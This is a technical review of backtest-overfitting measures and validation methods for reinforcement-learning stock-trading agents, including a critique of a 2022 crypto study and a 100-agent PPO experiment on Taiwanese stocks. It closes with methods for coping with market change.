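The deflated ratio needs only summary statistics. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) use the full return history of every trial to estimate how often picking the best one would have backfired. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the trial that ranks first in-sample (on the data used for choosing) ranks below the median out-of-sample. They estimate it as follows:

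1. Put the returns in a matrix, with one column per trial and one row per date.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Use half of the blocks as in-sample data and the rest as out-of-sample data, and repeat this for every possible choice of half.
4. For each choice, find the best trial in-sample and its rank *r* out-of-sample, where 1 is the worst of the *N* trials. Its relative rank is ω = *r*/(*N* + 1).
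5. Calculate the logit, λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the trial ranks below the median. The share of negative logits is the probability of overfitting.

For example, take four settings and four blocks of time, with returns in percent (shown here with a row for each setting):

| Setting | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
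| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | −2 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Setting A has the highest total, so an ordinary search would choose it. There are six ways to pick two blocks out of four:

| In-sample blocks | Best setting in-sample | Its return on the other blocks | Its rank there | ω | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 1 and 3 | A | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
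| 1 and 4 | A | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | B | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.41 |
| 2 and 4 | D | −3 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.41 |

Four of the six logits are negative, so the probability of overfitting is 67%. A setting picked at random would rank below the median only half the time. A's lead comes from block 1, and A ranks low on the remaining blocks whenever block 1 is in the in-sample half. The method measures rank rather than profit, so although four of the six choices ranked below the median, only two lost money. The best setting may also reliably beat the others and still lose money if all of them are bad.

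Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which give 12,870 splits, and suggest rejecting a strategy when the probability of overfitting exceeds 5%. They tried the method on 1,000 days of random prices, searching 8,800 trading rules that each bought or sold on certain days of the month. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the search gave less than a 1% chance that the rule's true ratio was below zero, but the probability of overfitting was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule's Sharpe ratio was only a little higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

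They acknowledge that leaving out failed trials lowers the estimate, as does padding the matrix with hopeless ones. The method can't detect wrong fees or look-ahead bias in a backtest, and it doesn't account for kinds of markets missing from the record. They also warn against using it as the target of a search, because a search can overfit that too.

A high probability of backtest overfitting also needs careful interpretation, because equally skilful settings would get the same result as equally useless ones. The in-sample and out-of-sample halves make up the whole record, so if settings have equal totals, one that beats its rivals in one half must trail them in the other. When Bailey and colleagues gave 100 random strategies a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole record, the probability came out close to 100%.

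This probably explains the odd pair of results in *Mitigating Return Drag and Regime Whipsaws in Sector Rotation* (2026), on a strategy for moving money between stock sectors. The strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.9976 after 15 trials, but the probability of overfitting across nine settings was 85%. The researchers reasonably take the second figure as a warning that the best setting in the past may not be the best in future. If the nine settings are nearly the same, though, it matters little which one an investor uses.

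*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) makes a different criticism, that the method neglects the strong correlation between the out-of-sample sets. A typical pair of the 12,870 splits shares about half its out-of-sample blocks. Bailey and colleagues put the estimation error below one percentage point, but that figure treats the splits as independent evidence. The splits all come from one price history, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

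### Walk-forward, K-fold and combinatorial validation

Picking the best backtest overstates performance less when validation scores are less noisy, and researchers divide the price history in three main ways to reduce that noise. One is the walk-forward test, which trains the agent on one period and validates it on the next. It imitates real trading most closely because the agent never trains on prices from after the validation period. But each setting gets only one validation score, from one stretch of the market, and if prices rose throughout, the settings whose agents held the most stock will tend to score best.

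K-fold cross-validation cuts the record into *K* blocks, validates on each in turn and trains on the rest. Every block counts once, so no single period decides the result. The drawback is that the agent usually trains on some data from after its validation period. Combinatorial cross-validation, which has the same drawback, holds out several blocks at a time and goes through every combination. With five blocks, the schemes compare like this:

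| Scheme | Splits | Blocks used for training | Validation uses of each block | Training runs for 50 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-forward, one split | 1 | 4 | 1 for the last block, 0 for the others | 50 |
| K-fold | 5 | 4 | 1 | 250 |
| Combinatorial, two blocks held out | 10 | 3 | 4 | 500 |

Information can leak across the boundary between training and validation blocks. If an agent sees the past 20 days of prices, its inputs on the first training day after a validation block are all validation prices. To prevent this, researchers delete training days that overlap with the validation period (purging) and some further days after it (an embargo). *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) uses a purge and an embargo of 21 days each. It holds out eight of ten blocks at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 complete test histories. These histories replay the same ten blocks with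 differently trained networks, so they show how much the results depend on the training data but don't add new market data. Reinforcement-learning programs should also start a new episode at each gap, or the agent will train on a price jump that never happened.

### The cryptocurrency study of 2022

Gort and colleagues applied these ideas to reinforcement-learning traders, arguing that the backtest profits of published agents may come from overfitting. They proposed estimating the probability that each agent is overfitted and rejecting any agent whose probability is 10% or more.

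Their agents traded ten popular coins on five-minute prices, with no slippage. They trained on 87 days of data, from 2 February to 30 April 2022, and were tested on 58 days, from 1 May to 27 June, when the crypto market crashed twice. Six hyperparameters with three to five values each gave 2,700 possible settings. The researchers tried 50 per agent, reasoning that 50 random draws have at least a 90% chance of including one of the best 5% (45 would be enough). Even when the 50 include a good setting, noisy scores may lead the researchers to pick a different one.

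For each hyperparameter setting, they cut the training period into five blocks of about 17 days, held out two at a time and trained on the other three, giving ten splits. They chose the setting with the best average score and retrained the agent on all 87 days. To estimate the probability of overfitting, they put the validation returns of all 50 settings into a matrix and cut it into 14 blocks. They did this for PPO, TD3 and SAC, and also trained two more PPO agents, choosing the settings of one by walk-forward validation and the other by K-fold validation.

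| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Verdict | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, K-fold | 7.9% | accepted | −55.54% |
| PPO, combinatorial | 8.0% | accepted | −34.96% |
| TD3, combinatorial | 9.6% | accepted | −59.08% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | rejected | −49.39% |
| SAC, combinatorial | 21.3% | rejected | −59.48% |
| Equal-weight portfolio | | | −47.78% |
| S&P crypto index | | | −50.78% |

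Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents earned higher returns than more overfitted ones, the equal-weight portfolio and the index. Their table supports this only for the combinatorial PPO, the one agent that beat the equal-weight portfolio. The other two accepted agents, TD3 and the K-fold PPO, both lost more than the rejected walk-forward PPO. They lost 57.3% on average, compared with 54.4% for the rejected agents. Across all five agents, a lower probability of overfitting goes with a higher return, with a rank correlation of 0.5, but five agents ranked at random would match or exceed that more than a fifth of the time.

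The winner's margin is also hard to interpret. The same algorithm lost 35%, 49% or 56% depending on how the researchers chose its settings, and the paper reports only one return for each method. In Djomo Goimba's study, five stock-trading agents that differed only in their seeds had returns up to 144 percentage points apart. The winning PPO agent had about half the volatility of the equal-weight portfolio, so it probably held a lot of cash. An investor with half in cash and half in the equal-weight portfolio would have lost only about 24%.

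Gort and colleagues also use a volatility rule that, like FinRL's turbulence index, overrules the agent and sells everything when CVIX, an index of crypto volatility, passes a threshold. They set the threshold at 90.1, the average value of CVIX from 6 to 12 May and from 9 to 15 June 2022. Those were the two crashes in the test period, so nobody could have calculated the threshold on 1 May. This look-ahead bias favours the agents over the equal-weight portfolio and the benchmark index, which had no such rule. The paper reports no results without the rule, so its effect is unknown, though four of the five agents still lost more than the equal-weight portfolio.

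The overfitting estimates are probably too low. The original method has one row per date, but Gort and colleagues first average each setting's returns across its ten validation sets, which cover different dates. For example, block 3 comes first in some validation sets and second in others, so if the program lines the sets up row by row, the same days can end up in both the in-sample and the out-of-sample half. A setting that suited those days by luck would then rank well in both. The 10% cut-off is also more lenient than the 5% cut-off that Bailey and colleagues suggest, which all five agents would have failed.

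Even a correct estimate could not have predicted the losses, because the training period ended just before the crashes. The method also only compares settings with one another. Four of the five learning rates in the grid were 0.0075 or higher, at least 25 times the rate in the FinRL Contests benchmark, so most of the settings may have trained badly and even the best may have been poor.

The study's practice of keeping the returns of all 50 settings is useful. It takes almost no extra work once the agents have trained, and it lets a researcher check whether the search found a better setting or only picked a lucky one. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* points out that readers can't run this check from the averages that papers usually print, because it needs the full returns of every setting. A sounder version of the experiment would set the volatility threshold from prices before 1 May, train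 several seeds per setting, and report the probability of a loss next to the probability of overfitting.

### Selection in recent work

Many researchers still tune on one validation period. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* compares 180 settings on 20 months of validation data. If these settings were independent and had no skill, the best would still score about 2.1 on average. Each training run can also produce up to 40 validation scores, one for every 50 episodes. The team then retrains the winning setting and uses the same validation period again to decide which saved version to keep. The final choice therefore depends heavily on luck, although the test result is not inflated, because the test data come later. Among the 100 agents that Lin and colleagues trained, validation scores were only a weak guide to test scores.

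*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 167 reinforcement-learning trading studies, by Pippas and colleagues, that found such weaknesses to be widespread. To avoid them, the paper develops a trading rule on 24 stocks, freezes it, and then tests it on 82 others. Any result found after that test can't count as confirmation, however good it is. The 82 stocks cover the same dates as the first 24, so the test shows whether the rule carries over to other companies but not whether it carries over to a later market, as the paper acknowledges.

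Gençay tested the effect of applying the deflated threshold during a search, using 53 searches of 100 candidates each. In 37 searches, the program could report a strategy only if it cleared the threshold, and 36 of these reported nothing. The other 16 had no threshold, and all of them reported a strategy. On held-out data, the confidence interval for the selected strategies' Sharpe ratio included zero in every group, so the threshold affected only what the program reported, not the strategies it found. A version that stopped once the threshold had stayed above the best score for several trials in a row reached the same outcome after eight or nine trials, about a twelfth of the full budget.

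## A test of 100 trained agents: market change, tuning or failed learning

Most of the experiments so far involved too few agents to show whether poor results came from a changed market, poor settings, an unlucky seed or a policy that never learned anything useful. In a study published in November 2026, Lin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They trained 100 PPO agents, compared them with random portfolios and a simple rule, and then scored them on the prices they had trained on. The agents did badly on those prices too, so a change in the market can't be the main cause.

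### The agents and their reward

The policy is a mixture of experts, a network in which a router divides the work among several smaller networks. Each day it outputs 104 numbers: a score for each of 103 Taiwanese stocks, and one number for how much of the money to invest. The environment buys the 15 stocks with the highest scores and ignores the last number, so the agents are always fully invested. Every purchase and sale costs 0.15% of its value. The reward, added up over a period, is

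$$R = 15\sum_t\left[\log(1+r_t^{\text{net}}) - \log(1+r_t^{1/N})\right]$$

Here r^net is the agent's daily return after costs, and r^{1/N} is the return of an equal-weight portfolio of all 103 stocks, rebalanced daily without fees. The agent's trades don't affect the second term, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. Because of the logarithms, *e* to the power R/15 is the agent's final wealth divided by that of the equal-weight portfolio. At R = 0 the two finish with equal wealth, and at R = −10 the agent finishes with about half as much as the portfolio.

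### Results in the test period

For each agent, Lin and colleagues kept the version with the best validation score. Of the 100 agents, 29 beat buy-and-hold in the test period, from January 2025 to July 2026.

To test whether the agents could pick stocks well, the researchers drew 200 random 15-stock portfolios that traded as much as the agents did. They also tested a momentum rule, which holds the 15 stocks with the highest returns over the past 60 days. The rule beat 82 of the 100 agents, even though the agents' inputs included each stock's 60-day return. The table gives test returns at the 0.15% charge and at two rates closer to what small investors in Taiwan pay, including a tax on sales. The figures use average turnover and are accurate to about one percentage point.

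| Charge per purchase or sale | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum rule | 308.2% | 294.8% | 271.7% |
| Buy-and-hold | 240.1% | 239.9% | 239.6% |
| Trained agents, median | 189.6% | 178.0% | 161.6% |
| Random portfolios, median | 187.7% | 178.5% | 162.7% |
| Agents that beat buy-and-hold | 29 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

The agents and the random portfolios perform about equally at every rate. Before costs, an agent picked at random beats a random portfolio 52% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 60%. The agents could still have modest skill, since 60% would correspond to a lead of about a third of a standard deviation. But the typical agent's picks beat the average stock by only about half of its trading costs.

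The 29 winners might still have learned something the other 71 hadn't. A typical pair of winners shared 3.8 of 15 stocks, compared with 2.9 in random groups of agents. To check whether this overlap came from learning, Lin and colleagues rebuilt the 100 networks as they were before training. The untrained networks that did well in a given period also held similar stocks, so some of the similarity among winners comes from the kind of portfolio that happened to do well in that market.

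### Tuning and repeated runs

The researchers searched for better settings with five seeds per configuration, and the best configuration's validation score was 13.4 points above that of the original settings. When they reran the original settings with five more seeds, the score was 8.2 points higher than in the first run, so most of the best configuration's lead could have been chance.

In a larger comparison, 100 new agents with the winning configuration raised the median excess return on the validation data from 6.0% to 13.3%. In the test period, the number of agents that beat buy-and-hold rose only from 29 to 35, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time (p = 0.36). With 100 agents per configuration, the researchers could reliably detect a rise to about 48, but confirming a rise from 29 to 35 would take about 950 per configuration. Tuning may have helped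 a little, but most agents still trailed buy-and-hold.

Tuning also made the validation score less useful for choosing agents. Among the original agents, validation and test scores had a rank correlation of 0.25, and 13 of the 25 agents with the best validation scores beat the fee-free equal-weight portfolio in the test. Among the tuned agents, the correlation was 0.02, and 9 of the 25 with the best validation scores beat the portfolio. The search had already picked settings that suited the validation period, so selecting again on the same data added little.

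Chance differences between runs were larger than any effect of tuning. The five runs from one seed finished between 83 points behind buy-and-hold and 307 points ahead of it, a spread of about 390 points, or 70% of the range across all 100 agents. Lin and colleagues suspect that the 15-stock cut-off magnifies rounding errors, because a tiny change in a score can swap the 15th and 16th stocks, but they didn't measure this. In a separate check on pairs of similar agents, two that shared nearly 14 of their 15 stocks on an average day could still end more than 300 points apart.

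### Four market periods

The researchers also tested each agent as it stood at the end of training, without selecting on validation scores, so 2022 to 2024 is out-of-sample as well. The last three columns give the difference from buy-and-hold in percentage points. The random portfolios here hold each set of stocks for 11 days.

| Period | Buy-and-hold | Agents that beat it | Agents, median | Momentum rule | Random portfolios, median |
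|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −13.0% | 42 of 100 | −3.9 | −11.3 | −5.8 |
| 2023 | +56.4% | 21 of 100 | −20.6 | +52.1 | −10.7 |
| 2024 | +32.9% | 14 of 100 | −27.1 | +24.0 | −13.1 |
| Test period | +240.1% | 18 of 100 | −96.3 | +68.3 | −47.2 |

Most agents lost to buy-and-hold in every period, and outside 2022 the median agent also did worse than the random portfolios. The market clearly changed between periods, since the momentum rule trailed buy-and-hold by 11 points in 2022 and led it by 52 a year later. In 2022 the rule lost to buy-and-hold at all seven lookback lengths tested, from 5 to 250 days.

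The number of winning agents falls from 42 to 14 over the first three years, which could suggest that a learned advantage wore off. Testing this explanation requires knowing how the agents performed before 2022.

### Scores on the training years

Lin and colleagues reran the trained agents over 2016 to 2021 and scored them with the reward used to train them. For comparison, they scored 20,000 portfolios of 15 random stocks each, bought once and then held.

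| Strategy | Return, 2016 to 2021 | Median R |
|---|---|---|
| 15 random stocks, never traded | +377.3% | +0.92 |
| Equal-weight portfolio in the reward | +348.9% | 0.00 |
| Momentum rule | +298.9% | −1.77 |
| The 100 PPO agents | +116.0% | −10.98 |

The typical agent finished with 48% of the equal-weight portfolio's wealth. Market change can't explain this, because the agents were tested with the same prices, fees and simulator they had trained on. Overfitting can't explain it either. Both causes left the momentum trader in the earlier example profitable on its training days, but these agents failed on theirs.

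A simple policy would also have done much better. The environment charges no fee when price moves alone shift the weights, so an agent that ignored its inputs and gave the same 15 stocks the same scores every day would have paid almost no fees and nearly matched the random portfolios. The gap between the random portfolios and the trained agents is 11.90 units of R, of which trading costs account for about 6.4 and picking worse stocks than a random draw accounts for about 4.6.

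PPO doesn't maximise exactly this score, since it discounts later rewards (γ = 0.995), trains on 800-day stretches and adds random noise to the agent's actions. The noise matters more than the discounting and shorter stretches, which are unlikely to account for the loss of half the wealth.

The training years also help explain the falling number of winners. At the end of training, the median agent's score was −9.75, meaning it trailed the equal-weight portfolio by about 10% a year on its training data. Measured the same way against buy-and-hold, it trailed by about 4% in 2022, 13% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 21% a year in the test period. Market change may therefore have worsened the results after 2022, but all 100 agents traded through the same few years, and a few bad years for their kind of portfolio would produce the same pattern.

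Market change explains part of the gap between the agents and the momentum rule. From 2016 to 2021 the rule earned 531.8% before costs but 298.9% after them, less than holding the stocks. An agent that learned to ignore momentum would have drawn the correct conclusion from its training data, but it would have missed the 68 percentage points by which the rule beat buy-and-hold in the test period.

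### The same network trained by imitation

The network might have been too small for the task, or its inputs might have lacked a useful signal. Lin and colleagues tested both ideas by training the same network to copy the momentum rule, without trial and error. The network first learned to reproduce the rule's 15 picks on each training day. A copy's small mistakes lead it into situations the rule never reached, so the researchers then ran the copy, recorded the situations it reached and trained it on what the rule would have done in them. They did this twice.

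Of 32 copies of the rule, 25 beat buy-and-hold in the test period, and 22 still did so at the highest trading charge. Without selection on validation scores, 31 beat it. Every copy's picks earned more than its trading cost. On an average day, the copies shared 7 to 10 of their 15 stocks with the rule, and 21 of them did better than the rule. Delaying every trade by one day cut the rule's return from 308% to 215%, below buy-and-hold. Five of the six copies tested with the same delay still beat buy-and-hold.

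The network can therefore represent a profitable policy from its inputs. But the researchers chose the rule after seeing it win on the test period, so its success doesn't show that anyone could have found the policy in advance. Du, Huang and Liao (2009), in *Why is there no momentum in the Taiwan stock market?*, had tried to explain why momentum strategies were not profitable in Taiwan. Bui, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum in machine learning*, still call Taiwan one of the few exceptions to the momentum effect, though they find momentum useful as an input to machine-learning models. A researcher working in 2021 would also have seen the rule lose to holding over the previous six years. The rule's test lead also depends heavily on its settings, ranging from 7 points with a 120-day look-back to 424 points with a 20-day look-back.

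### Starting PPO from a good policy

Lin and colleagues also used the copies to test PPO directly. They took eight copies with a median score of +0.89 on the training years and trained them with PPO for another 600 episodes. The median fell to −8.40, and the number of copies that beat buy-and-hold in the test period fell from 7 to 3. In seven of the eight, the overlap with the momentum rule's picks fell to about the level expected from random picking.

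The rule scores below zero on the training years, so the reward favours moving away from it, but not ending nine units lower. PPO had started from a policy that scored well.

One possible cause is the critic. Imitation trains only the actor, so PPO starts with a good policy and a critic whose predictions are useless, which could ruin the policy in the first updates. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on simulated robot tasks lost copied skills early in PPO training. Pretraining the critic as well, on the returns that the copied policy earned, reduced the steps needed to reach the target by 31% on average, though it didn't help on three of the 15 tasks.

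Lin and colleagues tried the same remedy in five of their eight runs, and all five collapsed. But the remedy reduced the critic's prediction error by only 18% to 36% in four of those runs, and in the fifth the error rose. Future returns are much harder to predict in a market than in a robot simulator, so PPO may never have started with a good critic. The test makes the critic a less likely explanation for the collapses but doesn't rule it out.

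### Exploration noise and trading costs

To measure the effect of PPO's exploration noise, the researchers ran the eight copies over the training years with and without it, and made no updates in either case. With the noise, the copies held nearly the same stocks, but their daily turnover, counting purchases and sales, rose from 21.5% of the portfolio to 49.9%. The median score dropped from +0.89 to −8.59.

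Fees explain almost all of that drop. The extra turnover of 28.4% a day, at 0.15%, over 1,447 days and multiplied by the factor of 15 in the reward, comes to

$$0.284 \times 0.0015 \times 1{,}447 \times 15 \approx 9.2$$

units of R, against a measured fall of about 9.5. The likely mechanism is that many stocks have scores close to the cut-off, so the noise pushes some above it and others below it every day, and the agent pays to swap them back and forth. All the experience PPO learns from then comes from a policy that looks poor, however good it is without the noise.

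PPO also made the noisy policy worse, so noise alone doesn't explain the collapse. In a second set of eight runs from the same copies, the agents' scores with noise averaged about −12.5 over their last fifty training episodes, compared with −8.59 for the copies before any update. The two figures cover different stretches of the record, however.

The researchers also cut the size of the noise from 0.368 to 0.100. They decided in advance that an agent would succeed if it kept at least 7 of the rule's 15 picks and finished within 2 units of its starting score. None of the eight agents met both conditions. Turnover in the first ten episodes fell only from 47.8% to 35.1%, so even small noise reshuffled the stocks near the cut-off. The share of updates that hit PPO's clipping limit rose from 5% to 42%, because with less noise the same change in the network's outputs changes the probabilities more.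 Final scores on the training years averaged −14.2, compared with −9.9 for the runs with the usual noise.

### Credit for stocks the agent never bought

The other possible cause is how PPO assigns credit. The probabilities in PPO's ratio ρ cover all 104 outputs, but only 15 of those outputs set the portfolio's weights. The other 89 matter only by staying below the cut-off, or not at all, yet random changes in them change ρ and so affect every update.

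Lin and colleagues replaced this with the probability of picking the 15 traded stocks one after another, known as a Plackett–Luce probability:

$$P(i_1,\dots,i_{15}) = \prod_{j=1}^{15} \frac{e^{s_{i_j}}}{\sum_{k \text{ not yet picked}} e^{s_k}}$$

Here *s* is a stock's score. If three stocks have first-pick chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance of picking the first and then the second is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. With this change, ρ varied 38 times less among the actions in a batch.

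This was the only version in which PPO raised its own score. It averaged +5.09 on the training years after training, compared with +1.40 for the copies it started from and −9.85 for ordinary PPO. Five runs ended between +10.7 and +21.4, but three ended between −12 and −20. No run met the success criterion, because the agents almost entirely abandoned the momentum rule's stocks, which the reward gave them an incentive to do.

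At a score of 20, an agent finishes with nearly four times the wealth of the equal-weight portfolio. It could do this by learning which stocks rose most between 2016 and 2021, which would be fitting noise, and the network's scores had almost no correlation with the returns that followed (0.0002). The test returns are inconclusive because the median was 430% for the versions with the best validation scores, against 178% for ordinary PPO, but 168% at the end of training, against 272%. There were only eight runs, all starting from copies of a good rule, so it is also unknown whether the change would help an agent that starts from random weights.

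### PPO on problems with a known answer

Other researchers have found that PPO can perform poorly in simulated markets that never change. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained it to play a broker who takes clients' orders and offsets them in the market, a problem with a known exact solution. Without random client orders, one of their two networks came close to that solution. With random orders, after four million training steps, the same network's average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the exact solution.

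Wong and Campajola also trained the network directly on the correct actions, and it learned to reproduce them closely. They ran that test without the random orders, so it doesn't strictly show that the network could represent the correct actions in the setting where PPO failed. They also checked the critic, which could tell good situations from bad ones but picked the better of two nearby trades 51.7% of the time, about chance.

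*Breaking the Dimensional Barrier* (Huh and Koo, 2026) reports a similar comparison on portfolio problems with known solutions, in which PPO stayed far from the right answer while the paper's own method found it. That method uses the market's equations, which a trader in a real market doesn't have, to calculate how each trade affects the outcome. Neither simulation proves that the Taiwanese agents failed for the same reason, but both show that agents can fail without market change or a shortage of data.

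### What limits the Taiwanese results

All 103 stocks have a price on each of the 2,561 days in the record, so no company on the list failed. The researchers picked the list by hand, partly knowing how the stocks had performed. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange, the main index rose 25.74% in 2025 to 28,963.60, and Focus Taiwan's *Taiex ends down as earlier gains eroded amid Middle East concerns* (2026) gives a close of 45,354.61 on 9 July 2026. The index roughly doubled over the test period, while buying and holding the list returned 240.1%. Some of the difference comes from weighting the stocks equally, since the chipmaker TSMC makes up over 40% of the market.

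The bias affects absolute returns more than comparisons, because every strategy chose from the same list. Lin and colleagues tested this by dropping the 38 stocks that had joined the list during the test period, and the momentum rule's lead over buy-and-hold narrowed only from 68 to 58 points. They also simulated the failure of 5, 10 or 20 companies, with losses of 30% to 100%. The trained agents never reached a majority of wins, and in those simulations they couldn't react to a failure, while the momentum rule could.

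Buy-and-hold is hardest to beat in a strong bull market, so 29 wins in 100 may understate what the agents could do in calmer times. The 2022 result is evidence against this, because 58 of the 100 also lost to buy-and-hold while prices fell. However, the agents could not move into cash, which is the most likely way for an agent to help in a falling market. The experiment therefore tests stock picking, not the kind of protection that DeepTrader's market unit is meant to provide.

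All strategies traded without slippage at the same closing price they used to make their decisions, which favours those that trade often. The researchers trained agents only on Taiwanese stocks, though they also tested the momentum rule on 98 large American companies. There it beat buy-and-hold after costs in 24 of 56 combinations of settings and periods, compared with 36 of 56 in Taiwan. All the agents had the same network design and the same 15-stock cut-off. The cut-off is involved in both suspected causes, so agents that can spread their money over all the stocks might not fail in the same way, but nobody has tested this.

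## Methods for coping with market change, and their results

The Taiwanese agents did badly even on their training prices, so methods for coping with market change could not have helped them. The methods in this section assume that training found a policy that worked for a while. Most either update the policy as new prices arrive or make it more cautious when the market looks unfamiliar.

### Rolling retraining

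The most common remedy is to retrain at regular intervals on a window of recent prices. Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, first presented at a workshop in 2023, did this ten times. Each window had five years for training, one for validation and one for testing, and the test years ran from 2012 to 2021. PPO agents divided their money each day among the 11 sector indices of the S&P 500 and cash. The researchers trained five agents with different seeds in each window, then started all five agents in the next window from the one with the best validation reward. This carries over what the best agent learned, but the five agents are no longer independent after the first window.

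The baseline for the agents was mean-variance optimization, which estimated each sector's average return and the covariances between sectors from the past 60 days, then chose the weights with the highest expected Sharpe ratio. Over the ten test years, the agents returned 12.1% a year on average with a Sharpe ratio of 1.17, compared with 6.5% and 0.68 for the baseline.

The optimizer was a weak baseline because it relied mostly on noise. For a sector with a volatility of 18% a year, an average return estimated from 60 days has an error of about 37 percentage points a year. Sood and colleagues report no results for a passive portfolio and charge no trading costs, although costs would probably have widened the agents' lead, since the optimizer traded more. The S&P 500 rose by an average of 14.8% a year over the same ten years, before dividends. The agents' worst drawdown was 33.0%, about as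 deep as the index's fall in early 2020. That crash lasted five weeks, too short for agents that retrain once a year to react.

Liu and Yang (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, retrained their agents each year on the previous ten years of data. The agents then traded the 200 largest US companies monthly for one year, buying some and selling others short. Mergers and company failures leave gaps in the price data, so a neural network first compressed the stocks' returns into a few common factors, guided by 94 company characteristics. Five agents with different seeds chose portfolio weights, and the final portfolio used the average of those weights. From 2000 to 2020 the PPO version returned 24.58%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.94.

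Under the paper's formula, that return covers all 21 years, which is about 1% a year above cash. Liu and Yang mention no trading costs. At 0.1% per trade, replacing a little over a fifth of the long and short holdings each month would cancel the return. The figure is the best of six combinations of algorithm and reward, and the worst lost 0.89%. The equal-weight and value-weight portfolios in the comparison lost 42.62% and 31.36%, but they also sold stocks short, so a passive investor would not hold them. The S&P 500 rose by about 156% over the period, before dividends.

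*Plan Before You Trade* tests yearly retraining more fairly, although its main subject is another remedy. For each test year from 2023 to 2025, it trained five algorithms on eight years of prices and chose their settings on the year between the training and test periods. It used five seeds and charged 0.1% on every purchase and sale. All five algorithms trailed buy-and-hold in both markets tested. On 28 Dow stocks they averaged between 10.8% and 13.8% a year, against 14.7% for buy-and-hold, and on 22 currency pairs they averaged between −0.2% and 1.2%, against 1.3%. SAC's stock returns varied by only 0.05 points between seeds and were close to those of an equal-weight portfolio, so retraining may have produced much the same broad portfolio every year.

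Unlike these studies, *MetaTrader* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same agent with and without retraining. The agent was trained on prices up to the end of 2018 and traded from April 2019 to April 2022, once with a fixed policy and once with a policy updated on the latest year of prices before the second and third test years. The table gives cumulative returns after costs on Chinese stocks from the CSI 300 index and US stocks from the Nasdaq-100. FactorVAE forecasts returns and trades by a fixed rule, while StockFormer is an earlier reinforcement-learning agent.

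| Method | Chinese stocks, fixed | Chinese stocks, updated | US stocks, fixed | US stocks, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 96% | 107% | 90% | 102% |
| StockFormer | 124% | 146% | 98% | 126% |
| Yuan and colleagues' agent | 144% | 184% | 130% | 158% |

Updating raised the return in all six cases. This is better evidence for retraining than a comparison with another method would be, but the tests covered the same three years in both markets, and each test included only two updates.

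### How long the window should be

Old data can mislead an agent, and a short window leaves it with little but noise. Suppose an agent estimates what a trade earns by averaging its last *W* daily results. The results have a standard deviation of σ, and the trade's true value drifts by a random step of typical size δ each day. The squared error of the average is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{W} + \frac{\delta^2 W}{3}$$

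The first term is noise, which shrinks as the window grows. The second comes from data that no longer describe the market, and it grows with the window. The total is smallest at *W* = √3 σ/δ. The table uses the momentum trader's daily noise of 1%.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from old data, drift of 0.001% a day | Error from old data, drift of 0.01% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.183% | 0.003% | 0.032% |
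| 1 year | 0.063% | 0.009% | 0.092% |
| 5 years | 0.028% | 0.020% | 0.205% |
| 10 years | 0.020% | 0.029% | 0.290% |

The best window is about 1,730 trading days, or seven years, with the slow drift and about 173 days with the fast drift. With the fast drift, the typical error even at the best window is 0.11%, more than the 0.1% a day that the momentum trader earns before fees, so no window length would let the agent learn the pattern reliably.

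Real markets also change abruptly. Two years after such a change, a five-year window still consists mostly of prices from before it. Nobody knows in advance how the market will drift, so the window length is another hyperparameter to choose. Sood and colleagues report results only for a five-year window, and Liu and Yang only for a ten-year one.

### Switching between policies

A trader can also keep several policies and choose between them, instead of renewing one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) described an early example, FinRL's ensemble strategy, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*. Every three months they retrained A2C, PPO and DDPG agents on Dow stocks, compared their Sharpe ratios over a three-month validation period, and traded with the best one for the next three months. FinRL's turbulence rule could override the chosen agent. From January 2016 to May 2020,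 with a 0.1% fee, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.30, against 0.47 for the Dow.

Switching between agents probably contributed little. The best of the three agents alone had a Sharpe ratio of 1.12, and a difference of 0.18 could easily be chance over a test of that length. A Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of returns has an error of about 2. If two agents' true ratios differ by 0.5, the better one has the higher ratio in validation only 57% of the time when their returns are unrelated, and about 71% of the time when their returns are 90% correlated. The turbulence rule may explain more of the lead over the Dow, because the test period included the Covid crash.

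*MetaTrader* (Niu, Li and Li, 2022), an earlier work unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' paper of the same title, replaces the validation contest with a learned choice of policy. Niu and colleagues first train several policies on the same prices. Each policy earns its usual reward but is penalized for departing from the trades of a different expert strategy. They then freeze these policies and train another to choose which one to follow in each holding period, based on the state of the market. They report a better balance of profit and risk than competing methods on three stock indices.

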